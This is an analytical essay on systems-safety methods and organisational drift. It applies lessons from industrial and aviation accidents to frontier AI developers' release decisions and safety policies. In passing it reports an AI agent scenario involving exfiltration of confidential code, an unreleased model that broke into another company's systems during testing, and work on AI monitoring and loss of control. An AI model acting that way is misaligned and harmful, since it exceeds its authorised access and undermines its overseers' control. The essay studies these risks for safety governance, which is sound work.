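| Chief executive approves a release | Withholds a repair that would bring a public model back within the limits (1) | Approves a model that exceeds the limits (1) | Approves a model before the required tests are complete, and it exceeds the limits (1) | Does not apply, because approval is a single act |
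| Chief executive restricts a public model | Leaves a model that exceeds the limits open to the public (1) | Withdraws a model that is within the limits and that hospitals rely on, without warning (2) | Restricts a model that exceeds the limits weeks after the evidence arrives (1) | Lifts the restriction before the fault is gone (1) |
| Safety group requires a test | Omits a test for a dangerous ability that the model has (1) | Requires an outdated test that wrongly clears a model over the limits (1) | Adds a test too late to finish before the launch of a model over the limits (1) | Drops the test after release, although updates take the model over the limits (1) |
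| Board halts releases | Allows another release although the model exceeds the limits (1) | Blocks a repair that a public model needs (1) | Acts after a model that exceeds the limits is already public (1) | Ends the halt while the next model still exceeds the limits (1) |

An order to restrict a model can be dangerous to give, but withholding it can also be dangerous. A rule such as "when in doubt, withdraw the model" would therefore reduce one hazard and increase the other.

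The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe order or why a safe order might not work. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons for an unsafe order: the controller breaks down, its decision rule is bad, it receives an unsafe order from another controller, or its process model is wrong. A process model can be wrong because feedback is false, missing or late, or because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback.

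In one scenario, the chief executive approves a model that exceeds the limits. The decision rule is to approve any model that has failed no tests. The safety group requires eight tests of 12 person-days each, or 96 person-days in total. The evaluation team has six people and receives the final version of the model 12 working days before launch, so it has 72 person-days and finishes six tests.

The safety group's summary form has boxes for tests the model passed and tests it failed, but none for tests that nobody ran. The chief executive therefore sees six passes and no failures, believes that the model is within the limits, and approves it, although one of the two missing tests would have shown that the model was outside them.

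Everyone did what the company asked of them. A year earlier, the same team had enough time because there were only five tests, which took 60 person-days. Since then the safety group has added three tests but has no control over staffing. The chief executive controls both the staffing and the launch date but receives no feedback on how long the tests take. Eight evaluators instead of six, or 16 working days instead of 12, would have been enough.

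This trace looks much like the backward chains that Leveson criticises, and an analyst who stopped at the staff shortage would be treating it as a root cause. But the shortage also helps to explain other entries in the table. For example, the chief executive may restrict a public model too late because the same six people also test the models already in use. The summary form would hide an unfinished test whatever the reason for it. The shortage and the form are both lasting conditions that make several accidents more likely, and a good analyst using STPA looks for such conditions across the whole table.

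The analysis leads to specific requirements. The company could count a test that nobody ran as a failure, have the evaluation team confirm that it has enough time before anyone announces a launch date, and let the head of the team report directly to the board. The invented developer also has no independent authority to decide whether a project has passed a milestone. Leveson and Thomas propose one in an example for engineering companies, so that the project manager does not make that decision.

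An STPA must also cover orders that are correct but have no effect. For example, the chief executive might delay the release after a sales manager has given a large customer access to the model. Better test reports would not prevent this, because the decision was right but did not reach everyone who could grant access.

### CAST and the explosion at Moerdijk

If the model later harmed people, investigators could use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), which applies the same logic after an accident. They would draw the control structure as it was at the time, then establish what each controller was responsible for, what it did, what it believed, and why its actions made sense given what it knew. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", which gives investigators an illusion of control while they fix one symptom after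 another and the same accident keeps happening.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates CAST with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. The plant was restarting after a short stop to replace the catalyst pellets in a reactor. Operators warmed the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the pellets and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the line to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. The protective equipment had worked as designed, but the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. The pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people nearby.

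CAST looks at what the operators knew when they made their apparent mistakes. They added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. They had no training in starting up this plant, and they expected alarms and pressure changes during a restart. Their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the reactor had too few sensors to detect hot spots. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Like the designers, they also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

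That belief had once been correct. Tests had shown that the original catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. The belief persisted at Moerdijk despite similar incidents at other Shell plants. Managers had let operators without the necessary experience write the start-up instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them. Dutch inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper, with a few spot checks on whether staff followed them.

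Each level of the analysis suggests a different remedy, such as more sensors, better training, new tests whenever the catalyst changes, or stricter inspections. An investigation that stopped at operator error would have recommended better training at most. But CAST depends on the evidence investigators collect. Leveson worked from the Dutch Safety Board's published report and could only guess at some of the managers' reasons, because the investigators had not asked the questions that CAST would have prompted.

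CAST does not remove hindsight either. Investigators already know which belief turned out to be false, and after any accident they can think of a control that would have prevented it. STAMP also defines accidents as the result of inadequate control, so finding inadequate control at Moerdijk is not evidence for the model. A real test would be whether analysts can find the dangerous gaps before they know the outcome.

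### Two applications to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that frontier AI developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius tried STPA on a scenario from an existing "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In the scenario, an AI agent does research inside the company that developed it and might send confidential code to outsiders.

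Mylius listed six possible losses and 18 hazards, chose one of each, and drew a control structure that included teams of people as well as software. Mylius then traced four unsafe control actions to possible causes. In the scenario where organisational causes matter most, the responsible team detects an attempt to send code out but delays shutting the system down, because the company is under competitive pressure to finish important research. The team believes that closer monitoring will be enough. Security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders, so, as in the release example, the people who see the danger cannot stop the work.

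Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. The study shows that STPA can produce plausible causes, but not that other methods would miss them, because no second team analysed the same scenario with a different method. The original safety case was only a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes and calls for a trial on a real system with information from its developer. The proposed pilot would need one or two people, and the hazards they found would be compared with those the company already knows and with the cost of the work. This would be a much better test, although the company would also need to check that the new hazards were real.

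Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STAMP to organize the many meanings of "loss of control" over AI. In their account, people lose control when a system no longer operates within its safety constraints. For each part of a control loop, they listed how the characteristics of AI could cause it to fail. This produced a table of prompts that analysts can use in the last step of an STPA.

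Several of their scenarios describe people in organisations. These people may know they should switch a system off but refuse because they depend on it for income or essential services. They may drop a safety rule after a period without accidents because they take that period as proof that the rule was unnecessary. They may also overestimate or underestimate what a model can do, or react too slowly to control it.

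The authors tried the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. This is weak evidence, because they wrote both the table and the test case. They did not compare their approach with others and do not claim that it is the best. They also limited the study to one simple loop, in which people control a system that contains AI, and to the period when the system is operating. The study left out managers and regulators, so the table offers little help with a release decision like the one above.

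Their definition of loss of control is also very broad. It covers a medical chatbot that breaks a safety constraint by recommending a dangerous dose, even if its developer can correct it the same day. The International AI Safety Report, which they also quote, reserves the term for cases where nobody controls an AI system and there is no clear way to regain control. The broad definition helps analysts find early weaknesses, but a count of "losses of control" under it would be a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe.

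Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for AI with human-level or greater abilities across most tasks. If people could not control such a system, no control structure would be adequate. Barrett and colleagues reply that an STPA could still be useful by showing designers that they should not build the system. This is reasonable only if the analysts can recognise that their controls would not work. If they overestimate those controls, the control structure diagram may give them false confidence.

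### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. Leveson is more cautious in her 2026 paper, noting that very few scientific comparisons exist with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a standard method in the chemical industry in which a team considers possible deviations in a plant, such as a pipe with no flow. She adds that in the published comparisons, the examples are often simple and beginners often do the STPA work.

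Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues the best of these comparisons. Before the plant opened, a HAZOP team examined its system for removing carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The team missed a requirement to close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down, and this gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. Both teams had more than ten years of experience with their methods, and both found ordinary problems such as blocked valves. Leveson reports that the main difference was what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered.

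This is a serious comparison, but it favours STPA from the start because it uses a plant where the HAZOP was already known to have missed something important. Measuring how often each method misses a hazard would require choosing many plants before anyone knew which would have accidents, then counting false alarms as well as misses. Single case studies are even weaker evidence. In *STAMP*, Altabbakh et al. (2014) applied the model to an oil and gas accident and found violated constraints at every level of the organisation, but an analyst who already knows about an accident and looks for violated constraints is likely to find some.

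The amount of work required is also uncertain. Mylius's analysis included at least 24 types of order, each of which can be unsafe in four ways, so there are at least 96 combinations before anyone looks for causes. Mylius also describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, Wong (2021) judged CAST more effective than the usual analysis of healthcare incidents, but found that a lack of time and knowledge made it hard to use in healthcare. An AI developer probably has the resources for a pilot like Google's. Repeating the analysis every time a model, a team or a launch plan changes would take much more work, though the company could reuse parts of the first analysis.

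The results also depend on the analyst. Leveson criticised chain models because investigators choose where the chain begins, but STPA analysts must also choose what to include in the system. The handbook describes a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little. If an analyst labels an order as feedback, for example, the same problem will come up again when they look for causes. This is true of links that the analyst draws incorrectly, but not of those they leave out. The release example does not include investors, who might push for an early launch, and nothing in the table would remind the analyst to add them.

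Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". A controller either gives an order or does not, and if it does, the order itself, its timing or its duration may be wrong. Every unsafe control action therefore fits one of these types, but analysts may still miss some. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis can guarantee that analysts will think of them all.

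A standard STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, not by the likelihood and severity of failures. One reason is that engineers have often dismissed dangers because they calculated them to be very unlikely. The handbook gives the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Mylius adds that there is little data on the most serious AI risks, so expert judgement may be the best option.

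The battery case is a good reason to distrust precise estimates based on little evidence, but it does not show that people can do without estimates. The invented developer has six evaluators and at least 15 unsafe control actions to prevent, and needs some idea of which are most likely and most harmful. STPA can rank them by the losses they could cause, but two routes to the same loss may differ in likelihood by a factor of a thousand. The strength of a control also has no unit, so a board told that its controls were "stronger than last year" would not know whether they were strong enough.

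STPA is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for deciding how much risk remains. Its results also go out of date, so Leveson and Thomas suggest writing down the assumptions behind each control and checking regularly whether they still hold. At Moerdijk, one such assumption was that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, and retesting the catalyst after each change in its composition could have shown that this was no longer true. The invented developer assumed that six people could finish every required test in 12 working days, which it could have checked with simple arithmetic each time the safety group added a test.

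## How organisations drift towards accidents

The hypothetical AI developer in the release example lost its margin of safety without anyone choosing to give it up, because the safety group added tests but nobody added staff. Safety researchers call it drift when an organisation's practices gradually move towards the edge of safe operation. A diagram of the control structure shows an organisation at only one point in time, so an assessor also has to ask which way its practices are moving and why.

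### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, whose work Leveson built on, published the best-known model of this drift in 1997. He pictured everyday practice as a point moving within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. An organisation that crosses the economic boundary goes out of business, and one that crosses the workload boundary asks more of its staff than they will accept.

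The point moves because people keep adjusting how they work. Managers want the same output for less money, which pushes practice away from economic failure. Staff look for easier ways to do the job, which pushes it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures tend to move practice towards the boundary of safe performance. Safety campaigns push back, but the other pressures continue after a campaign ends.

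The hypothetical developer could hire two more evaluators, which costs money, or ask the existing six to work at night, which adds to their workload. It could also skip two tests, and no one would notice a downside that week.

Organisations drift further because they get clearer feedback about cost and workload than about safety. A budget overrun appears in the monthly accounts and tired staff complain, but people often discover the safety boundary only by crossing it. *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005) describes how organisations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. Marais argues that performance and safety conflict less when managers judge both over a longer period. This should help where the organisation will eventually bear the consequences of its accidents, but less where the managers will have left by then or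 the harm falls on outsiders.

Several layers of defence can also hide the boundary, because a lapse in one looks harmless while the others hold.

Rasmussen's model has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how far an organisation is from an accident. A company with a clean record may have resisted the pressure, or may not have reached the boundary yet. The model is more useful for identifying which pressures an organisation feels every day and which it feels only after a disaster.

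### How a greasing interval grew

In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker traces drift through the maintenance history of a single part. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In an MD-80, a motor turns a long screw in the tail, and a nut travelling along the screw tilts the horizontal tailplane. The nut's thread carries a load of about 5,000 pounds and wears away without enough grease. On this flight the worn thread gave way and the pilots lost control.

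The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval then grew as follows:

| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Increase over the previous interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 | – |
| 1985 | 700 | 100–133% |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | 59% |

The last change replaced flight hours with a calendar limit of eight months. No step after 1985 lengthened the interval by more than 59%, but the final interval was seven to eight and a half times the original. Anyone who compared each proposal with the rule then in force would have seen a moderate change. Dekker argues that each decision made sense to the people who made it.

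A second safeguard, the check for wear, also became less frequent during the same years. Mechanics were supposed to measure the wear by checking how far the nut could move on the screw. The manufacturer recommended a check every 3,600 flight hours, but Alaska's interval grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. The airline was now greasing the part less often, which made it wear faster, and had fewer chances to notice the wear. At the last check, in 1997, the movement was exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. A second measurement showed less movement, and the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the part. Mechanics did not have to record the measurements, so nobody could see the trend.

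Dekker concludes that incident reports would not have revealed the problem. Before 1985, a missed check at 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident, but by 1996 the schedule allowed a much longer gap. The AI reporting system that Wei and Heim propose has the same limit, because staff report departures from the current norm and have no reason to report the norm itself.

But drift explains only part of this crash. Dekker writes that nobody broke any rules in extending the intervals, yet the recovered screw showed no sign of having been adequately greased when last scheduled. The airline had also made its only test fixture itself, and the fixture was far from the manufacturer's specification. An inspector could have found this fault before the accident by comparing the two.

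### Challenger and the burden of proof

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It describes how people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing bad has yet followed. Vaughan developed the idea from NASA's handling of the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets.

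The design did not allow for any damage to these rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them. They judged the risk acceptable because the shuttle had returned safely and each joint had a backup ring. Vaughan found that engineers at NASA and its contractor repeatedly noticed signs of danger, formally acknowledged them, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and the shuttle kept flying.

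They accepted more with each round. Erosion had first seemed an isolated problem, but they came to expect it as more flights returned with it in 1984. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had got past the main ring in two joints. On a flight that April, gas burned through a main ring and eroded its backup. In response, NASA formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for every later flight. NASA claimed that the rings had a safety factor of three because the erosion went only a third as deep as it would have to go for a ring to fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design called for no erosion at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

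On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. They recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which the boosters' seals had flown. They had reasons for concern but no proof that the seals would fail. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof had reversed by then, so that those urging caution had to show that a flight was unsafe, instead of engineers having to show that it was safe. Managers overruled the engineers, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

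Past success is evidence of safety, though often weak, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Before Challenger's final launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the chance of disaster were 10% per flight, a run of 24 safe flights would happen only about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴), so the record counted against a risk that high. If the chance were 4%, such a run would happen 38% of the time. The record was too short to distinguish a risk of 4% from one of 0.1%, and it included no flight in weather as cold as on the morning of Challenger's final launch.

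### Boeing and the missing outsider

An independent regulator should be able to see a departure that insiders have stopped noticing. Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how this protection can fail. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival aircraft, Boeing modified the existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. Modifying the 737 also let airlines avoid costly simulator training.

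The 737 MAX's new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare situations. During development Boeing gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, and assessed each change as acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

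The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for certifying the aircraft, but Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. In the terms of Leveson's model, the regulator depended for much of its feedback on the company it was supposed to control. Barkett and colleagues trace this to decades of mostly successful cooperation, during which trust replaced independent checks.

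The 737 MAX fits the theory of drift less well than Challenger does, because its first crash followed a few design decisions made under commercial pressure rather than a long series of flights with visible damage. It is better evidence of weak oversight than of the gradual acceptance of warning signs.

### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who knows how a story ends can arrange the earlier events into a path that leads there. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who were told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more likely than did those who were told nothing. The effect persisted when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

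Hindsight bias is the main objection to theories of drift. Dekker raises it against accident investigators, who can easily find holes in the defences after an accident. But it also applies to Dekker's own account, which follows the maintenance history of the one part that broke. Airlines lengthen many maintenance intervals, sometimes because experience shows that the original ones were too cautious. Dekker does not say how many of these changes led to no accident. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a longer interval is a warning sign or ordinary maintenance planning.

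The objection is weaker for Challenger, because engineers opposed the launch before they knew the outcome and the evidence for their concern already existed. When they discussed temperature, the participants compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission later included the undamaged flights as well. Seals had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than half a per cent. The commission chose the dividing line after the accident, so this figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. Still, the participants could have made the comparison before the launch.

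Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases, which include Three Mile Island, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. A fair test of the theory would have to record the norm, and each departure from it, before anyone knew the outcome.

### Four mechanisms applied to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms are present in frontier AI companies. One is production pressure, which comes from competition between the companies and between the United States and China. They argue that this pressure makes safety tests look like obstacles and has moved the burden of proof onto those who urge caution, as happened at NASA. But three of the four works they cite for this shift date from 2014 to 2018 and discuss AI races in general, so those three cannot show how companies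 now decide on releases.

A company draws false assurance from past success when it treats good test scores and an uneventful release as proof that the model and the tests were adequate. Each release without a catastrophe then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even if that model is much more capable. But new abilities can make a model's record irrelevant, just as the shuttle's warm-weather flights were irrelevant to its launch on a freezing morning.

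Structural secrecy means that division of labour and layers of management keep safety information from the people who could act on it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. These accounts are valuable, but people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of staff.

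The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write their own safety policies, carry out the evaluations and enforce the results. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX. The comparison is useful, but they also describe AI governance as embryonic, so the problem is closer to an absence of oversight than to the erosion of oversight that was once strong.

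The idea of deviance is similarly difficult to apply to AI. NASA had a design standard that ruled out erosion, and Douglas had recommended a greasing interval, but AI developers have no mature standard to depart from. Barkett and colleagues warn that common practice then becomes the standard.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. The evidence for drift is complete only after a disaster. The resignations and policy changes they cite fit drift, but they also fit organisations that are honestly learning under difficult conditions. AI failures are harder to inspect than a damaged seal, and AI developers discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the pressures remain, but concede that this is hard to verify.

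### A test for learning and drift

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of the companies' published safety policies, which are dated records of their standards, to distinguish learning from drift. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to competitors should become more firmly established.

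These predictions concern both what prompted a revision and which way the policy moved, and the two can come apart:

| Trigger | Policy becomes stricter | Policy becomes looser |
|---|---|---|
| New safety information | Learning | Unclear: the company may have found a precaution unnecessary, or explained away a warning |
| Competitive event | The company matches a rival's better safeguard | Drift |

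The unclear case matters because it includes Challenger. Each time NASA accepted more damage to the seals, it had received new safety information and carried out a technical review. A test that considered only what triggered each change would have classified the best-known example of drift as learning. The analyst must also ask whether the information justified the looser rule, which requires technical judgement and often access to the company's data.

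Some revisions happen without either trigger. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this general commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations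 on its own.

The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

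Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for industry-wide action. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as security against the most capable state attackers. The uncertainty about thresholds is new safety information, although it would also have been a reason for more caution.

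Changes to the policy's provision about competitors fit the prediction of drift. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. In version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower level of safeguards and promises to go further if it has a clear lead or if its competitors also have strong safeguards.

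Other changes count against this reading. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of its board, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. They had already thought a pause unlikely. Their argument is reasonable, but rewriting a rule to match expected behaviour also means that nobody can report that behaviour as a breach, as happened with Alaska's maintenance intervals.

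The change also differs from drift because Anthropic announced it and argued for it publicly, whereas NASA's engineers did not think they were lowering a standard. A deliberate response to competition is a third possibility besides learning and drift. The proposed test would count such a response as drift, but the remedy for drift is to point out a danger that people have stopped seeing. A company that already sees the danger and fears its rivals needs rules that apply to all of them.

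Anthropic's smaller revisions are even harder to classify. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, after completing its latest round three days late. This looks like the greasing interval, but Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and outsiders cannot tell whether the tests improved enough to justify the longer gap.

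### OpenAI's announcement of August 2026

OpenAI calls its equivalent policy the Preparedness Framework. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios called this a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

OpenAI said two developments had made the work more urgent. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that another model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios reports that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply as a reaction to the breach.

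The changes in practice were stricter and took time and computing power. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Giving up time and computing power is better evidence of learning than new wording, because it goes against production pressure.

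The announcement therefore looks like learning under the proposed test, but organisations that drift also often tighten their practice after a breach, as OpenAI did. NASA, for example, redesigned the booster joints after the Challenger accident but still lost Columbia in 2003. OpenAI's statement also describes new safeguards but does not give the framework's new text, so an analyst cannot yet judge from it whether the policy's wording became stricter.

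Other evidence is mixed. The Decoder reports that the April 2025 version let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided this did not increase overall risk. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, 16 days after the announcement. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The short interval may mean the safeguards were ready or that the company was in a hurry.

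Who applies the framework is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for each area of risk all report to its head of safety. The dispute matters for structural secrecy because a stricter policy may achieve little if nobody can see all the risks together.

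### How many revisions would be enough?

Two cases cannot show whether either company is drifting. News about competitors and news about safety are both so frequent that almost any revision will follow some of each. Suppose competitive events happen at random about once a month, and an analyst counts a revision as a match if one occurred in the previous 30 days. About 63% of revisions would match by chance. Two revisions would both match by chance 40% of the time, and the analyst would need seven matches out of seven to bring that probability below 5%.

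The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions up to July 2026, but several were minor or moved in both directions. Williams and Freund count twelve companies with such policies, so an industry-wide study would have more data, though companies that copy each other do not provide independent evidence.

Researchers need to assess a company's stated reasons separately from its revisions, because a company may give a safety reason for a commercial decision. Vaughan's account suggests that people can do so sincerely. If researchers took these reasons at face value, a company that admitted to competitive pressure, as Anthropic did, would score worse than one that kept quiet. They could reduce this problem by having one group judge whether each revision is stricter or looser without seeing its date or the company's explanation, while another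 group lists the important events in advance.

Researchers should also examine periods without revisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's framework dated from December 2023. A rule can keep the same wording and still protect people less as models become more capable, and a study that counts only revisions would miss this drift. If researchers publish their judgements now, before anyone knows which company will have a serious accident, hindsight cannot influence those judgements.

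## Which organisational conditions count as systemic factors

An assessor judging a company before it has an accident must decide which of its conditions to record. Thin staffing, competition and weak oversight all contributed to drift, but an accident may also follow a one-off careless act. A systemic factor is a lasting organisational or structural condition that makes many different accidents more or less likely. To use this definition, the assessor needs a way to tell such conditions from everything else that happened before an accident.

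### A test with four parts

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that many people prepare the way for an accident through their ordinary work, until a quite normal variation in somebody's behaviour sets it off. If an extra safety measure had prevented that one act, something else would very likely have released the accident later. This suggests looking for conditions with four properties:

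- they last longer than the events that led to one accident;
- they affect many possible routes to a loss at once;
- they work through other people's decisions;
- changing them would alter the risk of accidents other than the last one.

A road accident shows how a systemic condition differs from a root cause and a one-off error. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) describes a truck that went into a ditch on a slippery road. Its tank ruptured, and oil ran into a stream that fed a town's drinking water supply. The driver had been going too fast, which was a one-off error. An investigator might end the inquiry at a roadside boulder and call it the root cause of the rupture, but removing the boulder would make only that stretch of road safer.

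The road maintenance budget is a systemic factor. It lasts for years, affects every vehicle in the area, and works through the planners who decide which roads to treat. A larger budget could prevent a bus crash as well as another oil spill. Tight delivery schedules could also be a systemic factor if they led many drivers to speed.

An assessor can check the first three properties by looking at how an organisation works. The last is a prediction about accidents that have not happened, so it needs evidence from more than one case.

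### Mapping the levels with AcciMap

Rasmussen and Svedung drew the oil spill as an AcciMap, a diagram that places the causes of an accident on six levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, then local government and company management, then technical and operational management. The fifth level shows the physical events and the actions of the people involved, and the sixth shows the equipment and surroundings. Lines connect the boulder and the slippery road at the bottom to transport schedules, maintenance staffing, rules on dangerous goods and national transport policy.

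The people on the map, such as the official who set the road budget and the engineer who designed the tank, need not have broken a rule or even known of each other. Improvements based on one accident tend to be ad hoc, so Rasmussen and Svedung combine the maps of several accidents into a general one. They then add a map of how information travels between the people involved, which resembles Leveson's diagram of orders and feedback.

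An analyst could draw a similar map for an AI developer, starting from a small incident or from a hypothetical event such as the release of a model that exceeds the company's risk limits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the map's content, describing six organisational patterns behind past disasters and how each appears in AI. The following table combines these patterns with Rasmussen's levels and suggests what an assessor could look for.

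| Level and factor | How it raises risk | What an assessor could observe at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators: regulation | Rules lag behind the technology, so nobody outside the company requires or checks a precaution | Which safety duties are legally binding; whether an inspector can test a model and stop its release |
| The company's surroundings: market competition | Rivals' launches leave less time for tests and repairs | Days between the final version of a model and its launch; launch dates that moved after a rival's announcement |
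| Board and executives: leadership | Leaders reward speed, so managers below them choose it too | What bonuses depend on; the share of computing power for safety work; launches that leaders delayed |
| Management: authority and independence of safety staff | People who see a danger cannot stop the work, or fear for their jobs if they try | Who can halt a release; who sets the pay of safety staff; how often managers overrule them |
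| Between all levels: information flow | Warnings arrive late or softened, so people decide on the basis of a false picture | How long a real warning took to reach someone who could act, and how its wording changed on the way |
| Staff: workload and expertise | Tired or inexperienced people skip checks and miss signs of trouble | Tests planned and tests finished; alerts per reviewer; staff turnover |
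| Equipment: shared tools | Teams rely on the same filter or monitor and drop their own checks, so one flaw affects them all | How many products depend on one tool; whether records let an investigator reconstruct a decision |

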